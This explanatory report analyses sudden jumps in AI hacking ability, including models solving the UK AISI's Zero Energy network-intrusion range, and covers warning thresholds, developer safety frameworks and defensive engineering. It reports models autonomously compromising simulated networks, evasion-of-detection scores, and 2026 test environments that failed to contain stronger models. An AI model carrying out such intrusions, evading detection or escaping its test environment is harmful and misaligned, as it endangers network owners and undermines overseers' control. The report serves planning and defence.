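In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes the gains to human research but withholds the details, so outsiders can't check the claim. If the claim is true, it counts against the idea that AI systems had begun to improve themselves fast enough to cause the jump. It doesn't establish an algorithmic breakthrough, because "research" could mean one new training method, many small improvements, better data, or much more practice on hacking tasks with a method that everybody already used.

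A bigger training run with no new ideas could have put a model 7 months ahead of trend. Calling the jump an algorithmic breakthrough would therefore require an estimate of the model's compute-equivalent gain over older methods.

A secret known only to Anthropic can't explain why GPT-5.5 was ahead of trend at about the same time. The two companies' gains may have had a shared cause, such as more compute or heavier use of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. The gains were also clearest in writing exploits, a checkable task that suits reasoning training. AISI also found that recent models benefit more than older ones from a large token budget, so part of the advance was an ability to keep working productively for longer.

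This evidence suggests that the capabilities came from pushing known methods further. Something new may still have contributed to the gap between GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview, which neither a shared cause nor the published evidence accounts for. But the case can serve only as an example of a sudden capability whose origin outsiders don't know, not of a sudden algorithmic breakthrough. The origin matters little to someone who has to patch a network. It matters more for forecasting, because a capability built on methods that rivals already use will spread faster than one built on a well-kept secret.

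### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder test, called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows account systems for its offices, its administrators and its laboratory. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, the machines have automated protection, and the most powerful accounts have a dedicated workstation. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. To succeed, a model had to recover the scrambled form of the laboratory administrator's password, which an attacker can use in place of the password itself.

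AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two such models had solved it.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
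| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models received the objective but no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges.

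Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than its researchers had planned, though no login credentials. The models could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could break in from outside. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.

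The December result answers only part of the sceptics' objection about defences, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching the network. The best available evidence on stealth comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent both on individual network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 and 85 percent respectively. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent, barely above Sol's 51. Irregular did not see Astra succeed against fully hardened targets.

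These figures, taken together with the Zero Energy results, closely resemble the arithmetic of the 32-step task. GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most individual skills but failed the long attack every time, while its successor was somewhat better at those skills and completed the attack every time. This interpretation is likely but not demonstrated, because the two evaluations used different tasks. AISI's published comparison also doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to completing the attack.

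Benchmark scores from the autumn need similar care. OpenAI reported 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the Italian technology company noze, cites 39.0 percent on a version of the same test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. The model may have done better on the older flaws because it had read about them in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, a perfect score meant the original test had stopped being useful, much as AISI's longest tasks had in the spring.

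The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his caution that the test didn't show a model evading a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

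Actual attacks had changed in a more ordinary way. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, some of which knocked services offline. The attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. AI tools gave them no abilities beyond those available to ordinary criminals, but made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The first damage from a sharp rise in capability may thus come from old flaws that nobody has fixed, while public attention is on new ones.

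### Four verdicts

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity. AISI's horizons also put it ahead of the trend, but they can't be used to measure how far. The evidence on vulnerability discovery is inconclusive, and general AI ability shows no clear break from its trend. Mythos Preview may also have been the first point on a steeper trend. The Astra results make that more plausible, but nobody can plot that trend because no published scale covers both The Last Ones and Zero Energy.

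There is much less doubt that these models exceeded expectations. In April the public estimate of the doubling time was still eight months, though AISI's staff already believed it was nearer five. AISI then raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports its admission that progress still outpaced them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI on the Zero Energy test: "It was solved the first time we used it". AISI's forecasts fell short even though it had early access to the models, specialist staff and recent experience of underestimating them.

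Mythos Preview also crossed a threshold by becoming the first model to complete AISI's corporate attack. GPT-6 Astra crossed another on a network with no planted attack route. Both advances are real but narrower than the headlines suggest, because the models started inside the network and faced no active defenders. No public evidence shows that a model can defeat an alert security team.

Disclosure also contributed to the surprise, because Anthropic and the officials it had briefed knew of the progress before most defenders did. AISI's first public results were for a weaker checkpoint than the one Glasswing partners had. It published figures for the stronger checkpoint in May, about five weeks after those partners had started using it.

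## Planning with warning and planning without it

AISI reported in May 2026 that two models had exceeded its trend for hacking ability, and in December two newer models solved Zero Energy. A company that needed six months to strengthen its network could have started in May and finished by December, but this was too little warning for a hospital that needed two years to replace its equipment.

Planning with warning means choosing a sign in advance, watching for it and acting when it appears. Planning without warning means paying for protection, or at least preparation, before there is any sign.

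### Where to draw the warning line

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards must already be in place. Starting work on those safeguards at the threshold is too late, so planners also need a warning line, a lower level at which preparation begins.

Suppose an ability doubles at a steady rate and testers measure it at regular intervals. At worst, a model crosses the line the day after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The safeguard then takes its full lead time. A sudden jump may use up part of the remaining distance as well, so the line has to be this far below the threshold:

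distance in doublings = (lead time + interval between tests) ÷ doubling time + size of the jump in doublings

warning line = threshold ÷ 2^distance

The example below uses a threshold of hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, or 480 minutes, with tests every three months. The two doubling times are AISI's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026. The jump equals seven months of progress, the same as Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index of exploit tests. That index doesn't measure task length, so combining it with these doubling times only shows how the formula behaves.

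| Doubling time | Lead time | Jump allowed for | Doublings below threshold | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | none | 1.1 | 220 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | none | 1.9 | 127 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | 7 months of progress | 3.4 | 45 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 24 months | 7 months of progress | 7.2 | 3 minutes |

A planner who trusted the older estimate would have drawn the line at 220 minutes. If the ability really doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach the threshold 5.3 months after crossing that line. A late test could use up three of those months, leaving just over two for work that takes six.

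The last row describes an organisation like the hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the autumn of 2025, already had a horizon of 16 minutes, so models had passed a three-minute line before anyone at the hospital had heard of Mythos Preview. An organisation can't use a line that models have already passed to decide when to start, only to see that it should have started earlier.

A large enough jump has the same effect even when the lead time is short. At the newer rate, Sonnet 4.5 was about 23 months from the eight-hour threshold. Tests and preparation take nine of those months, which leaves room for a jump equal to 14 months of progress, or roughly an eightfold increase. To allow for a bigger jump, the planner would have to put the line below the current model. Otherwise, such a jump can take a new model from below the line to above the threshold between two tests.

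Continuous testing would raise the 127-minute line to 198 minutes, but preparation would still take six months. Shortening that requires work beforehand, such as finding every vulnerable machine or agreeing on emergency terms with suppliers. For encryption, Mosca's inequality similarly compares preparation time with the time left.

The formula also assumes that the test shows what the model can do. If a tight limit on computing makes a model look half as capable as it is, the planner loses one doubling time, which is 4.7 months at the newer rate.

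### How developers' safety frameworks used the idea

Several AI companies have published rules of this kind for their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests among the elements that three developers' frameworks share.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, each with its own measures against theft and misuse. It promised to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from further training and better tools. It designed the tests to trigger early, leaving a buffer of sixfold growth in effective compute before the real threshold.

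In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger and grows fourfold before the next test. That leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better algorithms contribute another threefold, effective compute grows about 12.3-fold, and the remaining buffer lasts:

12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(12.3) ≈ 1.9 months

Two months is very little time to protect a model against professional thieves. But Anthropic had also promised to pause training if the safeguards for the next level were not ready, and the pause was supposed to provide any lead time the buffer did not. A developer that controls its own training runs can plan this way, but the hospital can't because it has no power to pause anyone's training.

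The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. Its warning tests were meant to trigger while a model was still at least one such interval from the threshold. The minimum buffer therefore equaled the interval between tests, so in the worst case a model could reach the threshold by the time a test gave warning, leaving no time to prepare. Google DeepMind planned to pause development or deployment if safeguards were not ready, or to add protocols such as more precise tests.

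Both buffers were smaller than some past jumps. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training, for example, was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Nobody has shown that this gain applied to the dangerous abilities these frameworks cover, but if it did, it could have taken a model from below the warning level to above the threshold in one step.

Effective compute is also awkward to use as a warning, because a developer has to measure a model's abilities to know how much its effective compute has risen. Anthropic suggested tracking measures such as next-word prediction error. A method that greatly improves mathematical reasoning might barely change that error, and then only the test run every three months would detect the improvement. If a model had already passed the next threshold during training, the policy called for the company to lock down access immediately and for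 its leaders to consider deleting the model.

Testing in practice fell short of the rules. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the illustration above, that change alone would lower the 127-minute line to 82 minutes.

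According to the same entry, tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because the available techniques could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That may have been a fair judgment in 2024, but it meant that the buffer depended on abilities not jumping suddenly.

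Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained something close to the warning line in the formula. Its threshold was an AI that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its earlier checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time a model reached that checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met or nearly met its stronger security standard, and would begin testing for the full threshold.

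The 2025 policy set no such threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed further investigation and required no safeguards for them. Eleven months later, the company announced Mythos Preview.

### The rules of 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic had lost some of its confidence in preset thresholds. In the post announcing version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies ended.

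The formula should also include the time a test takes. If a conclusive study needs six months, the total delay in the illustration rises from nine months to 15, and the warning line falls from 127 minutes to 53. A quick test that gives too many false alarms may be more useful than an excellent one whose results describe last year's model.

Version 3 also changed what happens at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections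 set the pace. The company can still choose to pause, and some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do.

The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company does not stop a rival's model from reaching attackers. But the old promise to pause covered cases where safeguards took longer to prepare than the buffer allowed. Without it, the company must either have safeguards ready sooner or accept a period when they are not ready.

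Anthropic now promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months instead of fixed tests. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. This approach suits abilities that no single test can confirm or rule out, but it leaves more to judgment, and the company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument for safety. The policy's table has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research, but as of July 2026 it had none specifically for hacking.

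The research threshold matters for every other warning line. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year grows 81-fold instead. A sixfold buffer would last almost ten months at the first rate and less than five at the second. Anyone who had set a warning line using the old rate would have to move it.

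Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, lets the company test more often or adjust its alert levels if progress suggests that the buffer is too small. The company now does the full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, and later versions need another if they have become capable enough to undermine the original case for safety. The framework also has a threshold for hacking, defined by the added harm a model could enable.

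An alert does not always lead to new safeguards. If Google DeepMind decides that a model is still far from the threshold, it may respond by changing the alert level. That is sensible after a false alarm, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to release a product. An outside reviewer would make it easier to tell which of these reasons led to the change.

The same version adds "tracked capability levels", which cover less severe harm at lower levels of ability. These levels have their own safeguards, so they do more than give warning. So far they exist for weapons and for AI systems that might escape human control, but not for hacking. In a post about the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards during ordinary development, before a model reaches any threshold, so these safeguards don't depend on a warning.

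OpenAI's experience shows how little time can separate two capability levels. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" hacking ability, and also during development for a model with "Critical" ability. GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on February 5, 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High at launch, according to its system card. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it confirmed that classification in *Path to Astra* on September 1, less than seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch.

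If High served as the warning for Critical, a safeguard that takes six months to prepare would have been ready just in time, provided work had started on the first day. Reuters reported that OpenAI still had to pause some internal work on Astra in August because the work didn't meet its strengthened controls. The interval between the two levels can't be converted into a doubling time, because OpenAI had classed the earlier model as High only as a precaution and the levels describe different abilities rather than points on one scale.

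### Traditions that depend less on prediction

Business and military planners worked on this problem long before AI companies did. In 1975, the business strategist Igor Ansoff argued in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* that a firm should not wait to respond until it understands a threat well enough to make a full plan. He proposed a graduated response. While managers have only a vague sense of danger, they pay closer attention and make the firm more flexible. As the threat becomes clearer, they commit to expensive and specific action.

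A rumour about a new hacking method might justify making the equipment inventory that the hospital needs anyway. A convincing demonstration might justify separating the most fragile machines from the main network. Replacing them could wait for stronger evidence. This approach reduces the money and effort wasted on false alarms, but it still depends on some warning, and a secret method may give none until someone uses it.

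James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, and Dewar set out the method in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners look for the plan's "load-bearing" assumptions, the ones whose failure would force a major change. For each assumption that could fail, they choose a signpost that would reveal the failure, an action that might prevent it, and a hedge in case the assumption fails anyway.

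The supposed Soviet shortage of uranium ore was a load-bearing assumption. If American analysts had written it down and listed large shipments of calcium as a signpost, the Bitterfeld report would have been evidence against the assumption. But the right signpost is easy to choose in hindsight, so the hedge matters because it works even if the planners were watching for the wrong thing.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, tests a plan against a large number of possible futures. A computer varies the uncertain quantities together, such as the speed of progress and the cost of an attack, and searches for the combinations in which the plan does badly. Planners then revise it and run it again. They look for a plan that does acceptably well over a wide range, which may not be the best plan in the likeliest future. One common measure is regret:

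regret = result of the best plan for that future − result of the plan chosen

This avoids having to agree on one forecast. But if the people who build the model of the future don't think to include an attack, it will not appear in any of the model's thousands of runs.

In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli officer Meir Finkel assumed that some surprises will succeed and studied how armies recovered from unexpected weapons and tactics on the battlefield. One of the recovery mechanisms he described is a system for learning lessons and spreading them quickly. In the 1973 war, Egyptian infantry used portable Sagger missiles against Israeli tanks in far greater numbers than the crews were ready for. The crews worked out ways to spot the launches and disrupt the soldiers guiding the missiles, and other units adopted these tactics before the war ended.

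Software operators can do something similar by sharing a temporary fix before the official patch exists. But this kind of recovery requires most of the force to survive the first attack. An army can lose some tanks and learn from it. If an attacker wipes a hospital's only copy of its records, the lesson can help other hospitals but won't restore the records.

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that governments appoint a permanent devil's advocate for policy. This person would argue that a seemingly unlikely event will happen and press officials to prepare for it, or at least write a contingency plan. Intelligence agencies in the United States and Israel already have units that challenge the accepted analysis. The proposed post would challenge inaction, which fits the cases in which officials were warned and did nothing. However, an official who objects to everything may become easy to ignore.

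Langan Riekhof and Lin also recommend having several things in place before a crisis, including a trusted team of experts who can assess a new development quickly, rehearsed response plans, rules for a technology drafted before it matures, and agreed ways of informing the public. For instance, agencies could hold an exercise now in which a quantum computer has already exposed their old secrets. After a surprise, they want reviewers to examine why nobody had a contingency plan and what harm the lack of one caused, because an inquiry into missed warnings lets policymakers blame the analysts.

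Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that American leaders often foresaw the forces behind a crisis but did not plan for the most difficult form it might take. They want officials to be ready to adapt whether or not those officials expect rapid progress. The essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* makes a more modest proposal. It recommends leaving most current policies alone for now and developing plans for defensive systems and for checking that rivals keep agreements, so that governments can change course quickly when circumstances force them to. Such plans cost little and don't require agreement about forecasts. But a plan shortens only some delays. For example, it can't make new equipment arrive sooner if delivery takes two years.

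### When early protection pays for itself

Protection in advance is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

yearly probability of a jump × loss per month × months exposed > yearly cost of protection

The months exposed are those between the jump and the day when a safeguard begun in response would be ready. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year of a jump that would cost an organisation $50 million a month until it had caught up, which would take six months. Then:

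0.20 × $50 million × 6 = $60 million

Complete protection would be worth up to $60 million a year, and protection that stopped only half the losses would be worth up to $30 million. Protection that also stops ordinary attacks is worth more. So is protection against a loss big enough to bankrupt the organisation, because an average understates how bad that loss would be.

Full protection can pass this test and still not be the best choice. Suppose full protection costs $45 million a year, while for $5 million the organisation could rehearse its response, keep spare equipment and cut its exposure from six months to two.

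| Plan | Cost in a year without a jump | Cost in a year with a jump | Average at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and respond | $0 | $300 million | $60 million |
| Prepare to respond quickly | $5 million | $105 million | $25 million |
| Protect fully in advance | $45 million | $45 million | $45 million |

Preparation costs the least on average here, because it prevents two-thirds of the loss for a ninth of the price of full protection. The result would be different for an organisation that could not shorten its response. If the hospital needed new machines however much it rehearsed, for example, its choice would be between the first plan and the third.

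### False alarms, guesses and delayed benefits

The surprise of Sputnik led the United States to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the Soviet missile force. Estimates from 1957 and 1958 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961, which could draw on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. By then, the supposed gap had strengthened the case for building more American missiles.

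The analysts had some reason for concern, since the Soviet Union had tested such a missile and could have built many more. But they assumed that mass production would follow. Planners could make a similar mistake after a striking AI demonstration if they assume that attackers will soon use the method everywhere.

A false alarm can also rest on a great deal of evidence. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall the 2002 American estimate that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, deceived inspectors and obstructed their work. After the invasion, American forces found no such programme.

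When jumps are rare, most alarms will be false, even if the warning system is good. Suppose that a jump comes in 2 percent of years, and that the system detects 90 percent of jumps but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of the other years. In a thousand years there would be 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so fewer than one in six would be correct. This is a good reason to begin with steps that cost little and can be undone, as Ansoff advised, but a much weaker reason not to prepare at all, because the preparation in the table costs only $5 million in a year when nothing happens.

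The 20 percent in the calculation is made up, and the rest of the calculation depends on it. With Grace's historical rate of 0.1 percent a year, protection would be worth $300,000. With the 2 percent that Sempere suggested for AI if it jumps at all, it would be worth $6 million. Both rates are for jumps far larger than seven months of progress, so neither is right for a defender who needs half a year. Nobody has a long enough record of smaller jumps to estimate a better rate.

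A planner can partly avoid this problem by asking which probabilities would change the decision. In the example, preparing to respond quickly is cheaper on average than waiting if the yearly chance of a jump is above 2.5 percent, and cheaper than full protection if it is below 40 percent. Two people who put the chance at 5 and 30 percent can therefore agree on what to do. But the loss of $50 million a month is also a guess, and if both numbers are uncertain, the range in which one plan is clearly cheapest may be narrow.

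Acting early can also delay benefits. A developer that keeps a hacking model from the public also keeps it from many people who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. For a related reason, Google DeepMind recommends a moderate level of security against theft for its models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. Stricter measures would slow innovation, and automated defences may improve in response to the threat. Those improvements help only if defenders can install them, which is the hardest part for hospitals and factories.

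These lost benefits belong in the yearly cost. If full protection also slowed the organisation's work enough to lose it $20 million a year, the total would be $65 million a year, and full protection would no longer be better than waiting if the chance of a jump were 20 percent. Preparation usually sacrifices much less, because a rehearsed plan or a spare machine doesn't stop anyone from using a new technology.

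Most organisations will need both a warning threshold for abilities they can measure and some protection against jumps that could cross it undetected.

| | Planning with warning | Planning without warning | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| When work begins | When a test result crosses the warning line | Before any sign of a jump | Someone must decide beforehand what the work will be |
| What the planner has to estimate | Rate of progress, lead time and largest likely jump | Possible loss, lead time and a rough range of probabilities | Lead time matters in both |
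| When the money is spent | Mostly after the warning | Every year, even if nothing happens | Rehearsals and inventories are worth buying early |
| Best suited to | Steady progress that outsiders can measure | Sudden jumps and safeguards that take years to install | A shorter lead time makes either easier |
| How it usually fails | A model passes the line and the threshold between two tests | Money goes to the wrong protection, or the jump never comes | Written assumptions help people notice the mistake |

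## Engineering systems that withstand an unexpected attacker

A burglar needs skill and time to pick the mechanical lock on each door. But someone who finds a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock can make a card that opens every door with that lock, then publish the method for people who have no skill at all. In his 2017 essay *Class Breaks*, Schneier uses this example to explain a class break, a single discovery that defeats every system of a kind. He compares it to a flood, which hits everyone in town or no one, whereas burglaries and house fires hit a few homes each year. Unlike floods, attackers study the defences and look for a way around them.

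Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same records software, and each has a 1 percent chance of a break-in each year. If the break-ins are independent, there will be about ten in an average year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If the whole risk comes from one shared flaw, the average is still ten a year, but there are no break-ins in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 hospitals are open to attack. A national response team that can help 20 hospitals a year is almost always large enough if the break-ins are independent, but it can help only 2 percent of the hospitals when a shared flaw exposes them all.

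Patching flaws one by one works for steady risk, because a repair team can keep up as long as flaws arrive at a predictable rate. A new method for finding flaws could have wider effects than the hotel card, since it might expose many different programs in the same month.

### What the defender has to know

Some defences work only if the defender knows a lot about the coming attack, but others only require the defender to decide what must never happen.

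| Defence | What the defender must know | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The particular flaw | An attacker finds the flaw first |
| Detection rules | What the attack looks like | New tools, or misuse of ordinary ones |
| Memory-safe languages | The general kind of programming error | Errors of other kinds |
| Formal verification | Which properties to prove | A wrong specification, or faulty hardware |
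| Isolation | Where damage must not spread | A flaw in the barrier |
| Least privilege | What each account needs | Theft of a powerful account |
| Removing unneeded services | What nobody uses | Flaws in whatever remains |

The simplest detection rules look for the fingerprint of a known malicious file or the address of a known attacker. Kutscher (2026) says in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, that such rules are no longer enough, because attackers change addresses quickly and write custom programs that run only in memory. He recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead, such as a sudden bulk download. This approach requires less knowledge of the attacker's tools, but an intruder who uses the network's own administrative tools can still look like an employee.

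Keeping logs for longer helps even when every detection rule misses the attack. Intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for up to nearly 400 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. With older logs, investigators can search for the break-in once they know what to look for.

### Memory-safe languages

In the programming languages C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of how much memory each piece of data occupies and when the program has finished with it. Mistakes can let surplus data overflow into neighbouring memory, or let the program use memory it has already released, where an attacker may have put other data. Rust, a newer language, guards against both errors without anyone having to predict what an attacker will send. Its compiler rejects most programs that could reuse released memory, and checks built into the running program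 stop it from reading or writing outside a reserved area.

Errors of these two kinds account for 65 of the 95 public CVE records (entries in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities) that Anthropic (2026) listed in November on its dashboard of flaws found by its models. The share among all flaws may be lower, because memory errors tend to crash a program, which makes them easy for a machine to confirm.

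Google's Android has the best long-term record of switching to memory-safe languages. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities by 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with around 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code.

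A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws turn up at random, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines, so even the upper bound is about 900 times lower than the old code's rate. But people have had many more years to find flaws in the old code, so the comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage. The fall in Android's yearly total is better evidence.

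That one flaw was in an "unsafe" section, where the programmer takes over some of the checking. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is unsafe, partly because an operating system has to control hardware directly. Google caught the flaw before release. Android's memory manager would also have prevented an exploit, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden zones, and a program crashes if it overflows into one.

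Memory safety does not prevent flaws in a program's logic. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an outsider become an administrator without a password. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a study by the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first became known in the first half of 2026. A third were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins, which are written in a memory-safe language.

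### Formal verification

A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical specification of what the program should do and prove that the code meets it for every input. A computer checks each step of the proof.

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published such a proof for the seL4 kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Professional hackers later tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter for a US defence research programme. They started with full control of the computer partition that ran the camera, but failed to break out of it or disturb the flight.

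The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work because proofs can be checked, but people would still have to write the right specification.

A proof also relies on its assumptions about the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit the way processors work ahead to save time. Both recover secrets from small differences in timing, which the original seL4 proof did not cover.

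### Isolation, least privilege and fewer services

Designers who isolate the parts of a system assume that an attacker will take over one of them, and try to keep the damage there. For example, companies run programs in separate virtual machines, or put laboratories and offices on separate networks. The helicopter test shows how well this can work when the barrier is small and thoroughly checked.

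Ordinary software barriers have flaws too. Anthropic's dashboard lists one in Firecracker, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared servers. The flaw allowed a write outside the permitted memory on the server itself, even though Firecracker is written in Rust. Incidents in 2026 also showed that test environments built for weaker AI models could fail to contain stronger ones.

Separate machines can still depend on the same controls. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that encrypt the storage beneath a company's virtual machines and disable them all at once. Other attackers target backups. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in one case attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage. Mandiant advises companies to keep backups under separate accounts, in storage where nobody can alter them.

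Under least privilege, each person and program gets only the access it needs. If a clerk can reach two of a company's 200 servers, a thief with the clerk's password can reach those two directly but needs another weakness to reach the rest. It is hard to find good measurements of how much this helps, because companies rarely compare similar networks with and without it. Least privilege also makes the few powerful accounts more valuable to attackers. In some of Mandiant's cases, intruders took dozens of powerful passwords and keys from a company's credential vault in a single session. The laboratory in AISI's Zero Energy test had its own account system, and two models still obtained its administrator's credential, though a configuration error helped them.

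Removing a service takes less work than defending it. An attacker can't exploit a WordPress plugin that a hospital has deleted, however clever the exploit. VulnCheck's figures suggest that such optional software accounts for a lot of the risk, although they don't measure how many organisations avoided an attack by removing it. The hospital first has to know what software it is running, and someone usually turns out to depend on software that seemed unnecessary.

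### How quickly flaws get exploited and fixed

Most organisations depend heavily on patching, so how quickly they patch matters. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reported in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, covered more than 13,000 organisations in the year to October 2025. That was before the models of 2026 appeared. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an early figure for flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview.

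| What was measured | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimated) | Help Net Security |
| Median time from public record to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
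| Median time for organisations to patch a known exploited flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days (year to October 2025) | CyberScoop |
| Average time for developers to write a patch for a serious flaw | – | 2 weeks (May 2026) | Anthropic |

The minus sign means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The two studies use different sets of flaws and different starting points, so this figure and the 80 days can differ without contradicting each other. A mean can also differ greatly from a median. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws, one 90 days before its patch and the others 10, 20 and 32 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days and the median is 15. Fast patching would help with the three flaws exploited after the patch, but it would come too late for the first victims of the one exploited before.

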